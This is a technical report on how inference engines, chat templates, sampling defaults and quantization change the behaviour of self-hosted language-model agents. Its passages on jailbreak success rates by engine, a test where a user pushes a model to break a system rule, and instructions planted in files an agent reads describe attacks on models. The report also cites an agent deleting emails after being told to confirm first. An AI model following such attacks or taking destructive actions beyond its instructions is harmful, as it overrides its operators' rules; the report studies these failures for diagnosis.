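The five models ranked in the same order as on the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, where the DeepSeek model beat Qwen3 4B by one question but trailed it by five on the reference.

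### Ollama's hidden defaults

Ollama added a start-of-text marker to each prompt, even in the mode that is supposed to pass text through unchanged. The templates for Llama and the DeepSeek model already include this marker, so the models apparently read it twice. LMDeploy did the same with the DeepSeek model. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template has no such marker.

Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The usual method divides a positive score by the penalty, which can change decisions that were not close. For example, if the best token has a score of 14.2 and has already appeared, its score drops to 12.9, below a new token with a score of 13.0. Pape and colleagues removed each default separately and reran GSM8K.

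| Configuration | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 84.2 | 78.5 |
| Ollama, unchanged | 74.3 | 61.9 |
| Ollama, extra marker removed | 82.6 | 69.2 |
| Ollama, penalty removed | 76.0 | 73.5 |
| LMDeploy, unchanged | 84.5 | 73.5 |
| LMDeploy, extra marker removed | Not applicable | 78.2 |

For Llama on Ollama, the gains from removing each fault separately add up to almost exactly the missing ten points. For the DeepSeek model, they add up to more than the gap, so the two faults probably cause some of the same wrong answers. The study doesn't report a run with both faults removed. Removing the extra marker nearly closes LMDeploy's gap.

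The extra marker is a template error that the design was meant to exclude. It arose because an outside script applied the template and Ollama then added its own marker, so it may not affect people who use Ollama normally. The penalty is more likely to affect them, since it was still Ollama's fallback in version 0.31.1, long after version 0.13.5, which Pape and colleagues tested.

A repetition penalty could harm an agent more than a model solving maths problems. Tool calls are largely text the model must copy exactly, such as file names, customer numbers and tool names. If the log-file agent has just listed a folder, the penalty lowers the scores of the file names it needs to write. None of the engine comparisons here measured this effect on tool calls, but an operator can avoid it by setting the penalty to 1.0, unless the model's developer recommends another value.

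### Numerical drift

Small differences remain after the defaults match, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In the 16-bit format the study used, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2,048. Adding the two ones first gives 2,050. Engines add the same numbers in different orders to save time.

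Pape and colleagues switched off or replaced several of these optimizations:

- **Prefix caching.** The engine keeps its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt starts the same way. Processing a prompt in pieces changes the order of the additions. Switching this off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score on Ollama by 3.5 points and lowered it on llama.cpp by 0.5.
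- **CUDA graphs.** The engine records a sequence of operations on an NVIDIA graphics card and replays it. Switching this off moved GPQA scores by up to 1.5 points, in both directions.
- **Custom kernels.** These are an engine's own programs for the graphics card. When two tokens have exactly the same score, PyTorch, the software underneath Transformers, takes the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy's kernel picks whichever finishes first. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points.

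llama.cpp and Ollama also add up intermediate results in 32 bits, which rounds differently from pure 16-bit arithmetic. The researchers compared the engines layer by layer and found no single layer at fault. Small errors built up across the network until, occasionally, a different token had the highest score.

No optimization consistently raised or lowered scores. On GSM8K, none changed a score by more than about 1.1 points. The larger shifts on GPQA amount to seven questions, so they are weak evidence that any engine is worse. Drift matters much less than the default settings when choosing an engine, but it is harder to remove, because some optimizations can't be switched off and running without any would make the engine too slow to be useful.

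Drift can also make the same engine's results vary between runs. When the software always takes the highest-scoring token, repeated runs should give identical results. Most of the engines' results were identical across twelve runs, but vLLM's GPQA score for Qwen3 Thinking 30B varied by about 2.6 points either way.

One changed token can alter the rest of an answer because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. If two engines produce the same first eleven words of a solution, but one then writes "Let" and the other "First", the two solutions may still reach the same result, or one may set up the problem differently and get it wrong. On GPQA, Llama's answers on Ollama first differed from the reference at about the twelfth token on average, although Ollama's default settings probably caused much of this.

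Longer answers are more likely to diverge at some point. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, about 3% of 300-token answers would diverge, compared with 63% of 10,000-token answers. The study did find that reasoning models diverged more. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model's answers on Ollama averaged over 9,000 tokens shorter than the reference answers. Some of the missing text may have been repetition, since this model can get stuck in loops when it always picks the highest-scoring token.

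### Jailbreaks on different engines

Pape and colleagues also ran JailbreakBench, a set of jailbreak prompts. Attacks on the DeepSeek model succeeded 51.8% of the time on vLLM, and the success rate differed by 8.9 points between the most and least vulnerable engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all attacks on every engine.

The DeepSeek model complied with about half of the requests anyway, so the engine changed how often an existing failure occurred. A developer who tested it on any of these engines would have found the problem. The size of the effect is uncertain, because JailbreakBench's standard set has only 100 harmful requests, and comparing the highest and lowest results from six engines exaggerates chance differences. The cause is also unclear, because Pape and colleagues did not repeat the test with Ollama's defaults corrected.

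In the audit of quantized models described earlier, Kadadekar apparently changed both the number format and the engine, and refusals fell by up to 68 points. That is far more than the 8.9 points here, so the engine's arithmetic alone is unlikely to explain those losses, though a missing chat template still could.

### Default sampling settings

Most people let the engine sample tokens instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, often with its default settings. Zine and colleagues searched public code for inference settings and found that 78.9% of the available options are set in at most a tenth of the projects that use the relevant engine. The defaults therefore determine much of how a self-hosted model behaves.

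*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) lists these defaults. Besides the temperature, they include top-k, which limits the choice to the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p, which limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

| Software | Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Repetition penalty | Longest reply (tokens) |
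|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.8 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.1 | No limit |
| vLLM | Both | 1.0 | 1.00 | Off | 1.0 | 16 |
| Transformers | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.6 | 0.90 | 50 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Transformers | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | 1.1 | 20 |

Transformers uses the settings each developer publishes with its model, but the other two engines replaced them in this comparison. The vLLM row comes from vLLM's Python interface, so the vLLM server may behave differently. A 16-token limit would cut off most tool calls, so operators would notice it quickly.

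The other differences are easier to miss. Suppose the right token's logit is 3 points higher than that of the only alternative, which gives the right token a probability above 95% in all three programs. Transformers and Ollama then drop the alternative because the right token alone exceeds their top-p limit. vLLM keeps the alternative and picks it about 4.7% of the time. Over 20 such decisions, an agent using vLLM's defaults would make at least one wrong choice about 62% of the time.

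Masoudian and colleagues ran three models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias. They report that about 39% of the variance between engines under default settings remains when every engine always picks the highest-scoring token. They attribute the rest to sampling noise and default settings. The 39% is a rough figure, because the reported standard deviations don't match the variances and, as they acknowledge, the causes may interact.

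That 39% also includes effects other than numerical drift. One of the five options tested, LangChain, is a software layer that runs the same weights on the same engine as the reference and differs only in how it handles the prompt. It still moved Llama's scores by 4.9 points on average, nearly as much as Ollama (5.5 points), which applied its own template and used a separately converted file. The study therefore reflects what operators get in practice better than Pape and colleagues do, but it is less useful for isolating the engine's own effect.

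vLLM matched the reference almost exactly for Llama and for Gemma 3 1B but differed by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5. Masoudian and colleagues blame vLLM's arithmetic. The repetition penalty is a simpler explanation. Their list of matched settings for this test does not mention it, and Qwen2.5 is the only one of the three models for which Transformers applies a penalty and vLLM does not. When they matched the penalty in a test with sampling, the difference was smaller but did not disappear.

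A single setting can matter more than the choice of engine. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, running all their open-weight models on vLLM at 16 bits. One benchmark was set to stop generation at the first line break. Qwen 3.6 35B writes its reasoning before its answer, so the engine stopped before the model reached an answer. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before scoring raised its score by 85.9 points.

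In another benchmark, the paper specified random sampling, but the published code chose the highest-scoring token. For one security model with 8 billion weights, this changed the score by 40 points and switched 274 of 500 answers between right and wrong. Berriche and colleagues attribute most of the difference to whether the model followed the answer format, not to what it knew. Each of these two faults affected only one of ten models, so they show how much a wrong setting can matter, but not how often. Moonshot AI has also traced poor results with its Kimi models to misused decoding settings.

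### Four engines, one tool request

Benchmarks of single questions can't show how engines handle tools. Tang and Zheng (2026) tested this by sending the same kind of tool request to four engines with their default settings, according to Pape and colleagues in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*.

| Engine | Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 3 270M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
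| Ollama | Call returned as text | Structured tool call | Request rejected | Request rejected |
| llama.cpp | Call returned as text | Structured tool call | Reply returned as text | Reply returned as text |
| vLLM | Request rejected | Not tested | Request rejected | Not tested |
| SGLang | Call returned as text | Not tested | Reply returned as text | Not tested |

Ollama checks a label in the model's template and rejects tool requests for models without it, while llama.cpp runs the same files. vLLM rejects all tool requests until the operator sets the two flags described in the first section. Even with the flags set, vLLM's parser did not detect the Qwen model's call because the model wrote it as a block of code.

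The error message makes these rejections obvious, but the agent framework in the study hid it. The framework retried, then saved a general error message as though the model had written it. Someone who counted tool calls in those logs would conclude that Phi-3 and Gemma 3 made none, although neither model had received the request. Tang and Zheng recommend recording rejected and empty requests separately from the model's own replies, as some benchmarks already do.

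The study also measured how often models on Ollama wrote a valid call to an existing tool. Adding a plain-text list of tools and the expected format to the prompt raised the rate from 59% to 89% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and from 60% to 82% for Llama 3.2. When the researchers sent the list without the normal tool field, Llama's rate fell to 44%, probably because it had learned to use its own notation. These figures come from eight episodes per model, with 4-bit weights and random sampling. They support testing both ways of describing tools but are too limited to rank the models.

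One long episode can also distort such a rate. Under the plain-text method, 85% of the turns by Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B contained a valid call, but the average across episodes was 34%. Seven of the eight episodes failed within a turn or two, and the eighth repeated valid calls for 41 turns.

Constrained decoding made all nine local models write a valid call in every single-step test. When the researchers forced a call on every turn, the weaker models could no longer finish, and one ran for 869 turns before the researchers stopped it. An agent with a delete tool could do a lot of damage in that many turns, even if every call were valid.

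### Papers that don't name their engine

Readers often can't tell which engine produced a published score. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 and used a language model to find 9,018 that ran open-weight models. Of the 2,257 that provided no code, only 820 (36%) named the engine. The researchers checked samples of the language model's decisions by hand.

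A paper's code doesn't always show which engine it used. Of the 6,098 papers that linked to a GitHub repository, 460 linked to an empty, deleted or documentation-only page, and 1,778 had code but no list of the software needed to run it. The remaining 3,860, or 43% of all 9,018 papers, had both. Some code shows which engine it uses without a separate list, so these figures may overstate the problem. Pape and colleagues also searched the text of all 9,018 papers for engine names, but they report the results only for papers without usable code.

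Naming the engine wouldn't be enough, because the results above depend as much on versions and settings. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings, including the prompt, sampling method and scoring rule, in each of their eight benchmarks. They could not reproduce 44 of the 72 settings from the documentation alone. An operator who compares a self-hosted model with a published score may therefore be unable to tell whether a gap comes from a fault or an undocumented setting.

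### What these studies leave out for agents

None of these studies ran the same 16-bit agent through a long task on several engines. Pape and colleagues used single questions, and Masoudian and colleagues state that they did not cover conversations or agent tasks. Tang and Zheng ran agents, but scored them only on Ollama with 4-bit weights. They write that nobody has tested whether their rates hold on other engines.

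Agents depend more on the optimizations that cause drift than benchmarks of separate questions do. An agent framework resends the whole conversation at every step, so prefix caching applies to most of the text the model reads, while in such a benchmark it applies mainly to the opening that the prompts share. Agents also write more tokens per task than most single answers contain, and a changed token may alter an action as well as the wording. If one run deletes a file that another keeps, the two agents take their next steps with different files available.

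Other effects help the agent. It can correct a bad call after an error message, as the 4-bit Gemma 4 agents often did. If drift acts like the rounding error in weights, it would mostly tip close decisions and make the model's existing mistakes more common, rather than cause new kinds. Jang and colleagues' telecom tasks could test this, since about a fifth of the 16-bit Gemma 4 31B agent's calls there were invalid on vLLM. Running the same weights and prompts on llama.cpp would show how much that rate depends on the engine.

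Server load can also change a model's output. Engines such as vLLM and SGLang process several users' requests together, which also changes the order of the additions. When Pape and colleagues sent four requests at a time instead of one, scores on GSM8K shifted by less than a point. An agent tested on an idle server may therefore not behave exactly the same way on a busy one, even with the same engine and settings.

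## Comparing a self-hosted model with the developer's own service

An operator can't check every template, parser and engine setting separately, but can run the same tests on the self-hosted model and the developer's service and compare the results. Moonshot AI publishes tests of this kind for its Kimi models, and researchers have developed statistical tests that work for models in general. Both kinds of test need a correct reference, and developers' own services sometimes have faults.

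### Moonshot's checks for Kimi models

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains why the company built the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of tests released with Kimi K2.6. Users had reported odd benchmark scores for an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and Moonshot traced many of them to wrong decoding settings. It then made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering. The service also checks that the user's software sends the model's earlier reasoning back correctly.

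These rules have no effect on servers that other people run. Moonshot found a stark difference between its own service and another company's on a benchmark it calls LiveBenchmark, and tests of more providers showed that such differences were widespread. Moonshot gives no figures for these differences. It is concerned that users can't tell whether a bad result comes from the model or from the way someone serves it.

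The verifier has six checks:

| Check | What it tests | Faults it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the server enforces settings such as temperature and top-p | Wrong decoding settings |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, in about five minutes | Broken image input |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about many kinds of image | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths with very long answers | Cache bugs and damage from quantization |
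| K2VV ToolCall | Whether the model calls tools when Moonshot's service does, and whether the calls are valid | Lost or malformed tool calls |
| SWE-Bench | Complete coding tasks, carried out as an agent | None named |

A server has to pass pre-verification before the other checks run, presumably because a wrong temperature could distort all the later results.

The maths check can detect quite small faults. Moonshot's service scores 98.4% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems. Two runs of 960 answers on a healthy server should rarely differ by more than about a point. If an operator tried each problem only once, two extra mistakes would lower the score by 6.7 points. Each answer can be up to 98,304 tokens long, and errors in the key-value cache can affect more tokens in a long answer than in a short one.

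SWE-Bench is the closest of the six checks to what a self-hosted agent does, but Moonshot has not released its version because it depends on a sandbox, an isolated environment for running the model's code. Outside operators therefore have five checks, none of which tests an agent on a long task. Moonshot is looking for lighter agent tests.

Running the whole set took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H20 graphics cards, or roughly 240 GPU-hours. That is a reasonable amount of computing for a hosting company but a lot for someone running a model for personal use. The scripts also retry failed requests automatically, which helps a long test finish but may hide an intermittent fault unless the operator counts the retries.

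### Results from hosting companies and open-source engines

Before the six-part verifier, Moonshot AI had only the tool-call test. On 15 November 2025, it used this test to compare deployments of Kimi K2 Thinking, with a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 64,000 tokens per reply. The table shows nine of these deployments. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that fit the tool descriptions. The last column is the chance of making 20 valid calls in a row if errors are independent.

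| Deployment | Schema accuracy (%) | Chance of 20 valid calls in a row (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 100 | 100 |
| Fireworks | 100 | 100 |
| InfiniAI | 99.89 | 98 |
| SiliconFlow | 98.96 | 81 |
| GMICloud | 95.95 | 44 |
| AtlasCloud | 95.74 | 42 |
| SGLang | 95.52 | 40 |
| vLLM | 87.22 | 6 |
| Parasail | 87.14 | 6 |

All of these deployments except SGLang and vLLM are commercial services. Paying a company to run the model didn't guarantee better results, since Parasail did no better than vLLM. The last column overstates how often a task would fail, because most agents can recover from an invalid call, but it shows why a difference of a few points matters more for an agent than for someone who asks one question.

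Fireworks matched Moonshot's perfect score, so an outside company can serve the model without invalid calls. Moonshot's score depends partly on its Enforcer, which blocks calls to missing tools, and Fireworks may use something similar. Schema accuracy doesn't count lost calls, such as those in vLLM's first run of Kimi K2, so operators should also check how many calls a deployment makes.

Moonshot has a commercial interest in these results because it sells access to the same models. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* says that quality varies between providers and cites a test by Andon Labs in which the official service did much better at tool calls. Moonshot has published its own test, which reduces the concern about bias because the lowest-ranked companies can run it themselves.

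EvalScope's version of the test has 2,000 prompts, half of the original set, and includes Moonshot's recorded decisions, so self-hosters don't have to pay for Moonshot's service to get a reference. But the prompts average about 4,300 characters, or roughly 1,100 tokens of English. Most would probably fit even in Ollama's smallest default context window, so a server that truncates long conversations could still pass.

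### Testing whether two servers run the same model

Two different models can have the same benchmark score, so a matching score doesn't show that two servers run the same model. Equality tests send the same requests to both servers many times and compare how often each answer occurs. Most compare the text of the replies. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's choice of tools instead, because some agent services return only the tool call.

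AgentProv gives the model a simple request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that do the same thing under different names. Models have stable preferences among such tools, probably because of their training. The test has 20 situations of this kind and makes 50 requests for each, changing the order of the tools every time. It records which tool the model picks, with separate categories for no call and for a malformed call. For each situation, it calculates a distance between the two servers:

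T = Σ (share of requests where server A picks the option − share where server B picks it)²

The sum covers every option, and the test combines the distances for all 20 situations.

For example, suppose that in one email situation server A picks Gmail 30 times, Outlook 15 times and a plain mail tool 5 times, while server B picks them 20, 20 and 10 times. The distance is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.06. To judge whether that is large, the test pools all 100 choices, divides them between the two servers at random 1,000 times, and recalculates the distance each time. Random division would give a distance of at least 0.06 roughly one time in ten, so this situation alone doesn't show that the servers differ. If all 20 situations differed by that much, chance would be very unlikely to explain it. The test reports a difference when the total distance across the 20 situations is larger than 95% of the random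 ones.

Among 36 open-weight models with up to 14 billion weights, AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs and never reported a difference between a model and itself. A full test takes 1,000 requests per server and would cost less than a dollar at typical prices.

Quantized copies are harder to distinguish from the original because they are nearly the same model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM with the full-precision originals. AgentProv accepted both 8-bit copies and the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B as the same model, but rejected the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Two tests that compare text, MET (Model Equality Testing) and RUT (a rank-based uniformity test), also accepted both 8-bit copies but rejected both 4-bit copies.

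Four copies are too few to establish a safe number of bits, but the results are consistent with the small effects of 8-bit weights in most of the earlier studies. Two tests detected changes in the text of the 4-bit Qwen copy, but AgentProv, which measures preferences among equivalent tools, detected no change, so an operator who ran only AgentProv would have missed the difference.

A fault that affects only some requests may also go undetected. In one experiment, the researchers sent a share of GPT-4o requests to the cheaper GPT-4o mini. AgentProv detected the substitution when 60% of requests went to GPT-4o mini, but not when 50% did. A serving fault that corrupts one reply in ten would therefore probably go unnoticed, unless it changed tool choice much more than swapping the model did.

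### False alarms that are useful to an operator

Hosting companies sometimes add their own system message to each request, which changes the text of the replies even though the weights are the same. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested five models with three added system messages each. MET reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, RUT in 8 and AgentProv in 1. For three of the five models, MET reported a different model even when the added system message contained only a space.

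The researchers count these as false alarms, which is right for a customer checking whether a company has swapped the model. Someone who self-hosts already knows which weights they downloaded and wants to find faults in everything else. A test that reacts to a stray space is more useful to them, since a stray space was enough to remove Vicuna's refusals. Operators looking for template faults should probably choose a text-based test and investigate its alarms.

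AgentProv is also less stable inside an agent framework. It wrongly reported a difference for two of six models when a framework's standing instructions were added to the prompt. The instructions evidently changed which tools those models chose, so results from bare requests may not apply to an agent with a long system message.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues used another check that takes almost no effort. Most servers report how many tokens the prompt contained, and anyone with the developer's template can calculate how many it should contain. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, 44% of 75 open-weight deployments didn't match the official template. The same comparison on a private server would have caught several of the earlier faults. Kimi K2's missing marker would have made the count too low, and Ollama's repeated start marker would have made it one too high. The check would miss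 a wrong marker with the same number of tokens as the correct one.

Five of the deployments on OpenRouter had exactly one extra token. Wang, Zhao and colleagues treat this as a sign of a hidden system prompt, but one token can hold very little text. For the three Llama models among the five, a repeated start marker is at least as likely. That doesn't explain the extra token for Qwen3 14B, because Qwen3's template has no start marker.

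As published, none of these methods measures safety. The Moonshot checks don't test whether the model refuses harmful requests or follows its system message, and equality tests compare tool preferences or ordinary text. A server could pass all of them and still refuse harmful requests less often than the developer's. An operator could adapt the method by sending the same few hundred harmful requests to both servers and comparing how often each refuses.

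### Models that developers release at 4 bits

Most studies of quantization compare a compressed model with a 16-bit original. That comparison makes less sense for models that developers train and evaluate at 4 bits, because the 4-bit version is then the reference.

According to NVIDIA's *kimi-k2-thinking* (2025), a copy of the model's description, Moonshot used quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding, in the later stages of training Kimi K2 Thinking. All the published benchmark results come from INT4 weights. The description calls the twofold gain in speed "lossless" but includes no 16-bit scores for comparison.

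OpenAI took a similar approach with its two open-weight models of August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the later training was done with most of the weights in MXFP4, a format that takes 4.25 bits per weight because every 32 weights, at 4 bits each, share an 8-bit scale. These weights make up more than 90% of each model, and rounding them reduces the larger model from well over 200 GB at 16 bits to 60.8 GiB. OpenAI's Hugging Face page, *gpt-oss-120b*, confirms that all evaluations used the same format.

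The published scores for gpt-oss therefore already include the effects of 4-bit rounding. If a 4-bit gpt-oss behaves badly, ordinary quantization is not a sufficient explanation, since the developer's version is also 4-bit. The number format alone also doesn't indicate how much quantization has degraded a model. Kaya found a large change with MXFP4 after converting a finished 16-bit Llama model, whereas OpenAI's models had a chance to adapt to the format during training.

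An operator can still lose this advantage by converting the file. Converting an MXFP4 or INT4 model to GGUF may round the weights a second time, to different levels. The developer didn't train or evaluate the model with the resulting errors. The original and the converted copy could both still be "4-bit".

Other settings can matter more than precision. The gpt-oss models have three reasoning levels, which the operator sets in the system prompt. gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5% at the high level and 50.4% at the low level on AIME 2025 without tools. It scored 67.8% and 49.4% at the same levels on the retail tasks of Tau-Bench, a predecessor of the benchmark that Jang and colleagues used. OpenAI's headline results use the high level. A template that drops the system prompt would drop the reasoning level along with the operator's rules.

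### What OpenAI asks of software that runs gpt-oss

OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* is a guide for people who write or test software that serves the gpt-oss models. It identifies three places where existing software is likely to go wrong.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models need prompts in harmony, OpenAI's chat format. OpenAI warns that an incorrectly built prompt causes cascading errors and, at a minimum, worse tool calls. The engine also needs new code to handle the MXFP4 weights and the models' unusual design. OpenAI published two reference implementations and checked vLLM's implementation for correctness.

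The third requirement applies to the agent framework as well as the engine. A gpt-oss model can call tools in the middle of its reasoning, and the software must return that reasoning to the model with each tool result until it gives a final answer. Suppose the log-file agent plans to list the folder, pick out the old logs and ask the user before deleting them. If the software drops this reasoning after the first tool call, the agent has the folder listing but not its plan to ask. It may still work out from the system message that it should ask, but it has to do so again after each tool call.

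Once the model has given its final answer, the model card instead tells developers to remove the reasoning from earlier turns. Software can therefore differ from the reference by keeping too much reasoning or too little. Some programs also call the field that carries the reasoning `reasoning`, while others call it `reasoning_content`, so a framework that looks for the wrong name could lose the reasoning without raising an error.

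OpenAI provides a script for checking an implementation. It sends requests involving tools and tests whether the model calls the right tool and whether the server returns data in the right form. A good server should have no invalid requests and score above 90% on both pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k is usually defined as the share of test cases that succeed in at least one of *k* attempts, and pass^k as the share that succeed in all of them.

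The second measure is much stricter. If each attempt succeeds 98% of the time, pass^k for five attempts is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. A server at that level would look healthy on the test, but an agent that needed 20 correct calls without retries would finish only about 67% of the time. OpenAI describes the script as a smoke test, which finds major problems but doesn't guarantee accuracy.

OpenAI therefore recommends benchmarks as well. It supplies the code it used to run AIME (16 attempts per problem), GPQA (8 attempts) and HealthBench, a set of health conversations (one attempt). OpenAI says an operator who gets scores similar to its own and passes the tool tests "likely" has a correct implementation. Like Moonshot's checks, the procedure does not test refusals, although the model card reports many refusal tests and an operator could in principle repeat some of them.

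### Three faults in Anthropic's own service

Developers also make serving errors, and their service can change from one week to the next. Claude models aren't open-weight, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three faults that overlapped in its service in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a context window of a million tokens, where they got worse replies. A routine change in how the system distributed requests made the problem more common from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much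 more than others.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors.

The last fault involved the choice of the next token. Anthropic's software calculated probabilities at 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chips, ran some operations at 32 bits. The operations could then give different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024 for the case it knew about. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a different error in the compiler. A fast method for finding the most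 probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

This kind of error is more dangerous for an agent than rounding noise because it can also change decisions that were not close. An agent that strongly favoured asking before deleting a file could start a delete call instead. Anthropic doesn't report any such case.

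Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop in quality that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, as Jang and colleagues' telecom agents did. Testing changes on small groups of users before wider release didn't catch the faults either.

User reports eventually led to the discovery. The complaints began in early August but at first looked like the normal mix of feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. It announced fixes for all the known causes on 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September, according to its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025).

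An outsider who used Claude as a reference during those weeks could have blamed the wrong system for a difference. Someone who compares a self-hosted Kimi model with Moonshot's service could make the same mistake if the service is faulty that day. Repeating the comparison on another day is a simple precaution. Moonshot's recorded replies also help because they don't change, although they would include any fault present when Moonshot recorded them.

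### Finding and fixing a fault on a private machine

Anthropic found its faults because a large number of people used the same service and complained. A private operator has only their own experience. Suppose an update doubles the share of tasks that an agent gets wrong, from 2% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, the operator would need about 1,100 tasks before the update and 1,100 after it. At 20 tasks a day, each set would take nearly two months. In practice, the operator will notice only severe or unusual faults, such as Thai characters in an English reply.

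Operators of self-hosted models also have to apply fixes themselves. When Anthropic reversed a change, its users had nothing to install, but people who self-hosted Kimi K2 had to find and download the corrected template. Updates can introduce new faults, as some of vLLM's did.

However, diagnosis can be easier on a private machine. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can read users' conversations, which made it harder to reproduce the faults. Someone who self-hosts can save every prompt and reply, replay a bad one with the same settings, and change one thing at a time, such as going back to the previous version of the engine to see whether the problem disappears. A single server also has no router that could send requests to the wrong group of machines, and with only one user the batch size rarely changes.

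After the incident, Anthropic planned more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that serve its users. An operator could do a smaller version of this by saving about 50 real conversations with their agent and rerunning them after every update. The set could include some long conversations and some where the agent should refuse or ask for permission. These tests would probably miss a fault that affects 1% of replies, but they should reveal a broken parser or a missing system message within minutes.

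### What the safety evaluations disclose

Operators need to know how the developer ran the safety tests to judge whether the results apply to their own setup. The cards for gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking, both from 2025, give only part of this information. The table shows the settings for the safety tests, or for the benchmarks if a card lists no safety tests.

| Setting | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking (NVIDIA's copy) |
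|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Refusals, jailbreaks, conflicting instructions and others | None listed |
| Number format | MXFP4 | INT4 |
| Engine | Not stated | vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers recommended, but not stated which one produced the scores |
| Chat template | Harmony is the training format, but the card doesn't specify the template for each test | Not stated |
| Context window | Maximum of 131,072 tokens, length in tests not stated | Maximum of 256K tokens, length in tests not stated |

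Precision is the best documented setting, which is useful because operators worry about it most, but the missing details matter at least as much. OpenAI tested refusals on conversations with many turns, but an operator can't tell whether any were long enough to fill a small context window. The model card for Kimi K2 Thinking gives scores for maths, coding, search and health questions but none for refusals, so an operator has no safety figure to compare with.

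The gpt-oss model card helps distinguish failures the model already had from those introduced by self-hosting. In one test, a system message told the model not to write "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user message tried to make it write the phrase anyway. The 120b model resisted in 78.0% of cases and the 20b model in 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for OpenAI's proprietary o4-mini. Since OpenAI had already measured this kind of failure, it isn't evidence of a fault by itself when a self-hosted gpt-oss-20b agent breaks a system rule under pressure from a user. A faulty template could make such failures more frequent, however.

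These tests put the conflicting instruction in a user's message, so they don't cover instructions planted in a file that the agent reads through a tool. OpenAI trained the models to give tool results the lowest priority, below user messages, but a template that merges the two roles would undo this.

OpenAI states in the card that tests of open-weight models should ideally "reflect the range of ways that downstream actors can modify the model". It applied this principle to deliberate misuse by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Accidental changes are far more common than such attacks, but the card's safety tests don't include a wrong template, a second round of quantization or a shortened context window. OpenAI does warn that companies may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products.

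### Has a serving fault caused a real accident?

No public report appears to trace a real accident, such as lost files or money or leaked data, to a serving fault in a self-hosted agent. The documented cases come from benchmarks, bug reports and controlled experiments. Wang found the lost Kimi K2 tool calls in a test, and the users who reported truncated prompts in Ollama described bad answers but no damage.

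In the closest real incident, Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted emails after she had told it to confirm first. The researchers who later recreated the incident studied an agent framework's summary, which dropped her instruction. An inference engine that cuts the start of a prompt could also drop such an instruction, but this incident doesn't show that one did.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that such accidents don't happen. To show that a serving fault caused one, an investigator would need the exact tokens the model received, the versions and settings of the engine and template, and a rerun on a correct server. Default logs often omit these details, as the truncation and template cases showed. An operator who finds that an agent has deleted the wrong files will probably blame the model and may never check the serving software.
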